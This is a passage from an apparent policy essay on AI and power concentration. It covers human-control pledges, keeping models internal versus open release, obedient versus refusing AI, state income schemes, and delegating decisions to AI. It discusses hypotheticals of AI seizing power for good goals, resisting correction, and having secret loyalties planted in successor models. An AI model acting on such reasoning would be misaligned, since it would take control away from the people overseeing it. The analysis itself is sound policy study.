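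The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen write that the result by early December was no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Which humans keep control

Political leaders have started to promise human control of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military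 SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

These promises address loss of control over AI but don't specify which humans should have that control. A general who commands an automated army satisfies the principle of human control, and so does a dictator who uses obedient AI to read every citizen's messages. A stronger rule would require several people who answer to different institutions to approve the use of force, much as rulers once needed their soldiers' consent. Rulers have less reason to agree to such a rule, because it would limit their own power as well as that of machines.

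The two countries have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack, but it does little to protect citizens in either country if their own government turns AI against them.

### Keeping strong models inside companies or giving them away

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest models, according to reporting by Madison Mills that VandeHei and Allen summarise. Some want to stop training new ones. Mills's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) also reports that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

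Keeping a model internal stops criminals and foreign governments from using it through a public service. It also lets the company limit the model's tools and watch it more closely. But Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, before the public was involved, and an internal model that helps with research can affect later models.

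Secrecy also gives a few people exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which is one of the Forethought report's main risk factors for a coup. In November, Anthropic publicly disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but a company or government with a practical attack could keep it secret and read other people's messages.

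Open release has nearly the opposite effects. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and study it, and no company or government can easily cut off a protest movement's access. But users can remove the guardrails, and if the model turns out to be misaligned, nobody can recall or switch off every copy. A dictator can also download the model and train it to help the secret police, without depending on a foreign company that might object.

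Openly releasing AI models is an unreliable defence against rule by a few. It works best when the published models are nearly as good as the secret ones and ordinary people can afford to run them. If a ruler has a much stronger private model and most of the computing power, free access to a weaker one may not help the public much.

The Forethought paper suggests sharing capabilities with several independent stakeholders. A company might give a strong model to outside auditors, the legislature and safety teams at rival companies without releasing it publicly. This would prevent any one group from having exclusive access while keeping the number of copies small enough to track. But someone has to choose the recipients, and a government that chose only its allies would concentrate power further.

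### AI that obeys and AI that refuses

The argument for obedience is that developers cannot yet be sure what values a model has learned. An operator can correct a model with bad values if it stops when told to, but a model that acts on its own judgement may resist correction because it believes it is right. Davidson's point that an AI system with excellent goals might still seize power to achieve them also supports obedience.

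An obedient AI is dangerous when its operator gives a criminal order that a human soldier or official might have refused. Rules that require AI to obey the law help, but they may not be enough. In one Forethought scenario, engineers ask for ethical limits on an AI system that will replace senior staff. Managers persuade the company that the limits would reduce productivity, so the system follows any legal instruction, including one to put secret loyalties into its successor. In another, a president demands AI that puts presidential orders first, with minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

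The conflict is smaller if people distinguish refusing an order from resisting whoever gave it. A soldier can refuse to fire without arresting the general who gave the order. An AI system could decline to help with a coup and still let people switch it off or retrain it. Researchers at Forethought want AI research systems to refuse attempts to insert secret loyalties or get around security, which is compatible with accepting shutdown and retraining.

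But if the president can retrain the system, the president can train it to stop refusing. A mistake in the system's values becomes permanent if nobody can retrain it. One answer is to allow changes to the system's values only with the consent of several independent institutions, such as the developer, a court and the legislature. That would protect people from one ambitious leader, but not from institutions that conspire or all rely on the same AI for advice.

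Someone also has to decide what the AI refuses to do. A company that makes this decision gains influence over what elected governments can do, as the Pentagon complained in its dispute with Anthropic. If the government decides instead, the limits may not restrain the officials who most need restraining. Published rules at least let voters, courts and customers see what the company or government has chosen.

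### Protecting incomes through the state

None of these measures would stop AI from replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

The most obvious remedy for lost wages is redistribution, in which the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This could prevent poverty, but people who once had some bargaining power over their employers would instead depend on a government that gets its money from AI companies.

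Suppose two families each live on $4,000 a month, but one earns it from two employers and the other receives it from the state. A single official decision could leave the second family with nothing. If the government also uses AI to identify protesters, it could stop their payments as easily as officials in Henan reportedly changed depositors' health codes. State payments that protect people from the economic effects of automation could therefore make political coercion easier.

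A government could reduce this dependence by giving people shares in AI companies instead of monthly payments. Shareholders would receive income without applying for it each month, and might get voting rights in the companies. But they would still depend on the state to protect their property. Constitutional rights to an income, or payments from several independent funds, would make it harder for one official to cut people off. All these protections need courts that can overrule the government, so they work best if people adopt them before losing their other leverage.

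### What can wait and what AI should decide

Davidson would not rush into such remedies, because he thinks people can deal with slow problems as they appear. He adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if everyone were about to lose even basic security, they would have a very strong incentive to fix the problem.

This is a good argument for delaying measures that would still be available later. A government can raise welfare payments when unemployment rises, and by then it will know more about who needs them. It is a weaker argument for delaying measures that depend on the public's bargaining power. Workers can demand shares in AI companies while the companies still need them, but once they don't, workers may have little to offer in return, however strong their incentive to solve the problem.

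Davidson also replies that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In his view, requiring a human to make every important decision could lead to deaths without giving people more of what they want.

Altman and Brockman disagree with part of this. They warn that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Davidson can reply that people benefit from a good doctor without understanding all of the treatment, but patients can compare doctors and usually find out whether they recover. People might have no similar way to check a superintelligent government adviser, particularly if every other adviser used the same model.

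The case for handing a decision to AI is strongest when people can judge the results and take the decision back. A city can let AI plan its bus routes and return to human planners if passengers complain. Handing over command of the police is much harder to reverse, even if the AI is well aligned at first, because anyone who later changed its goals could use the police to stop people from changing them back.
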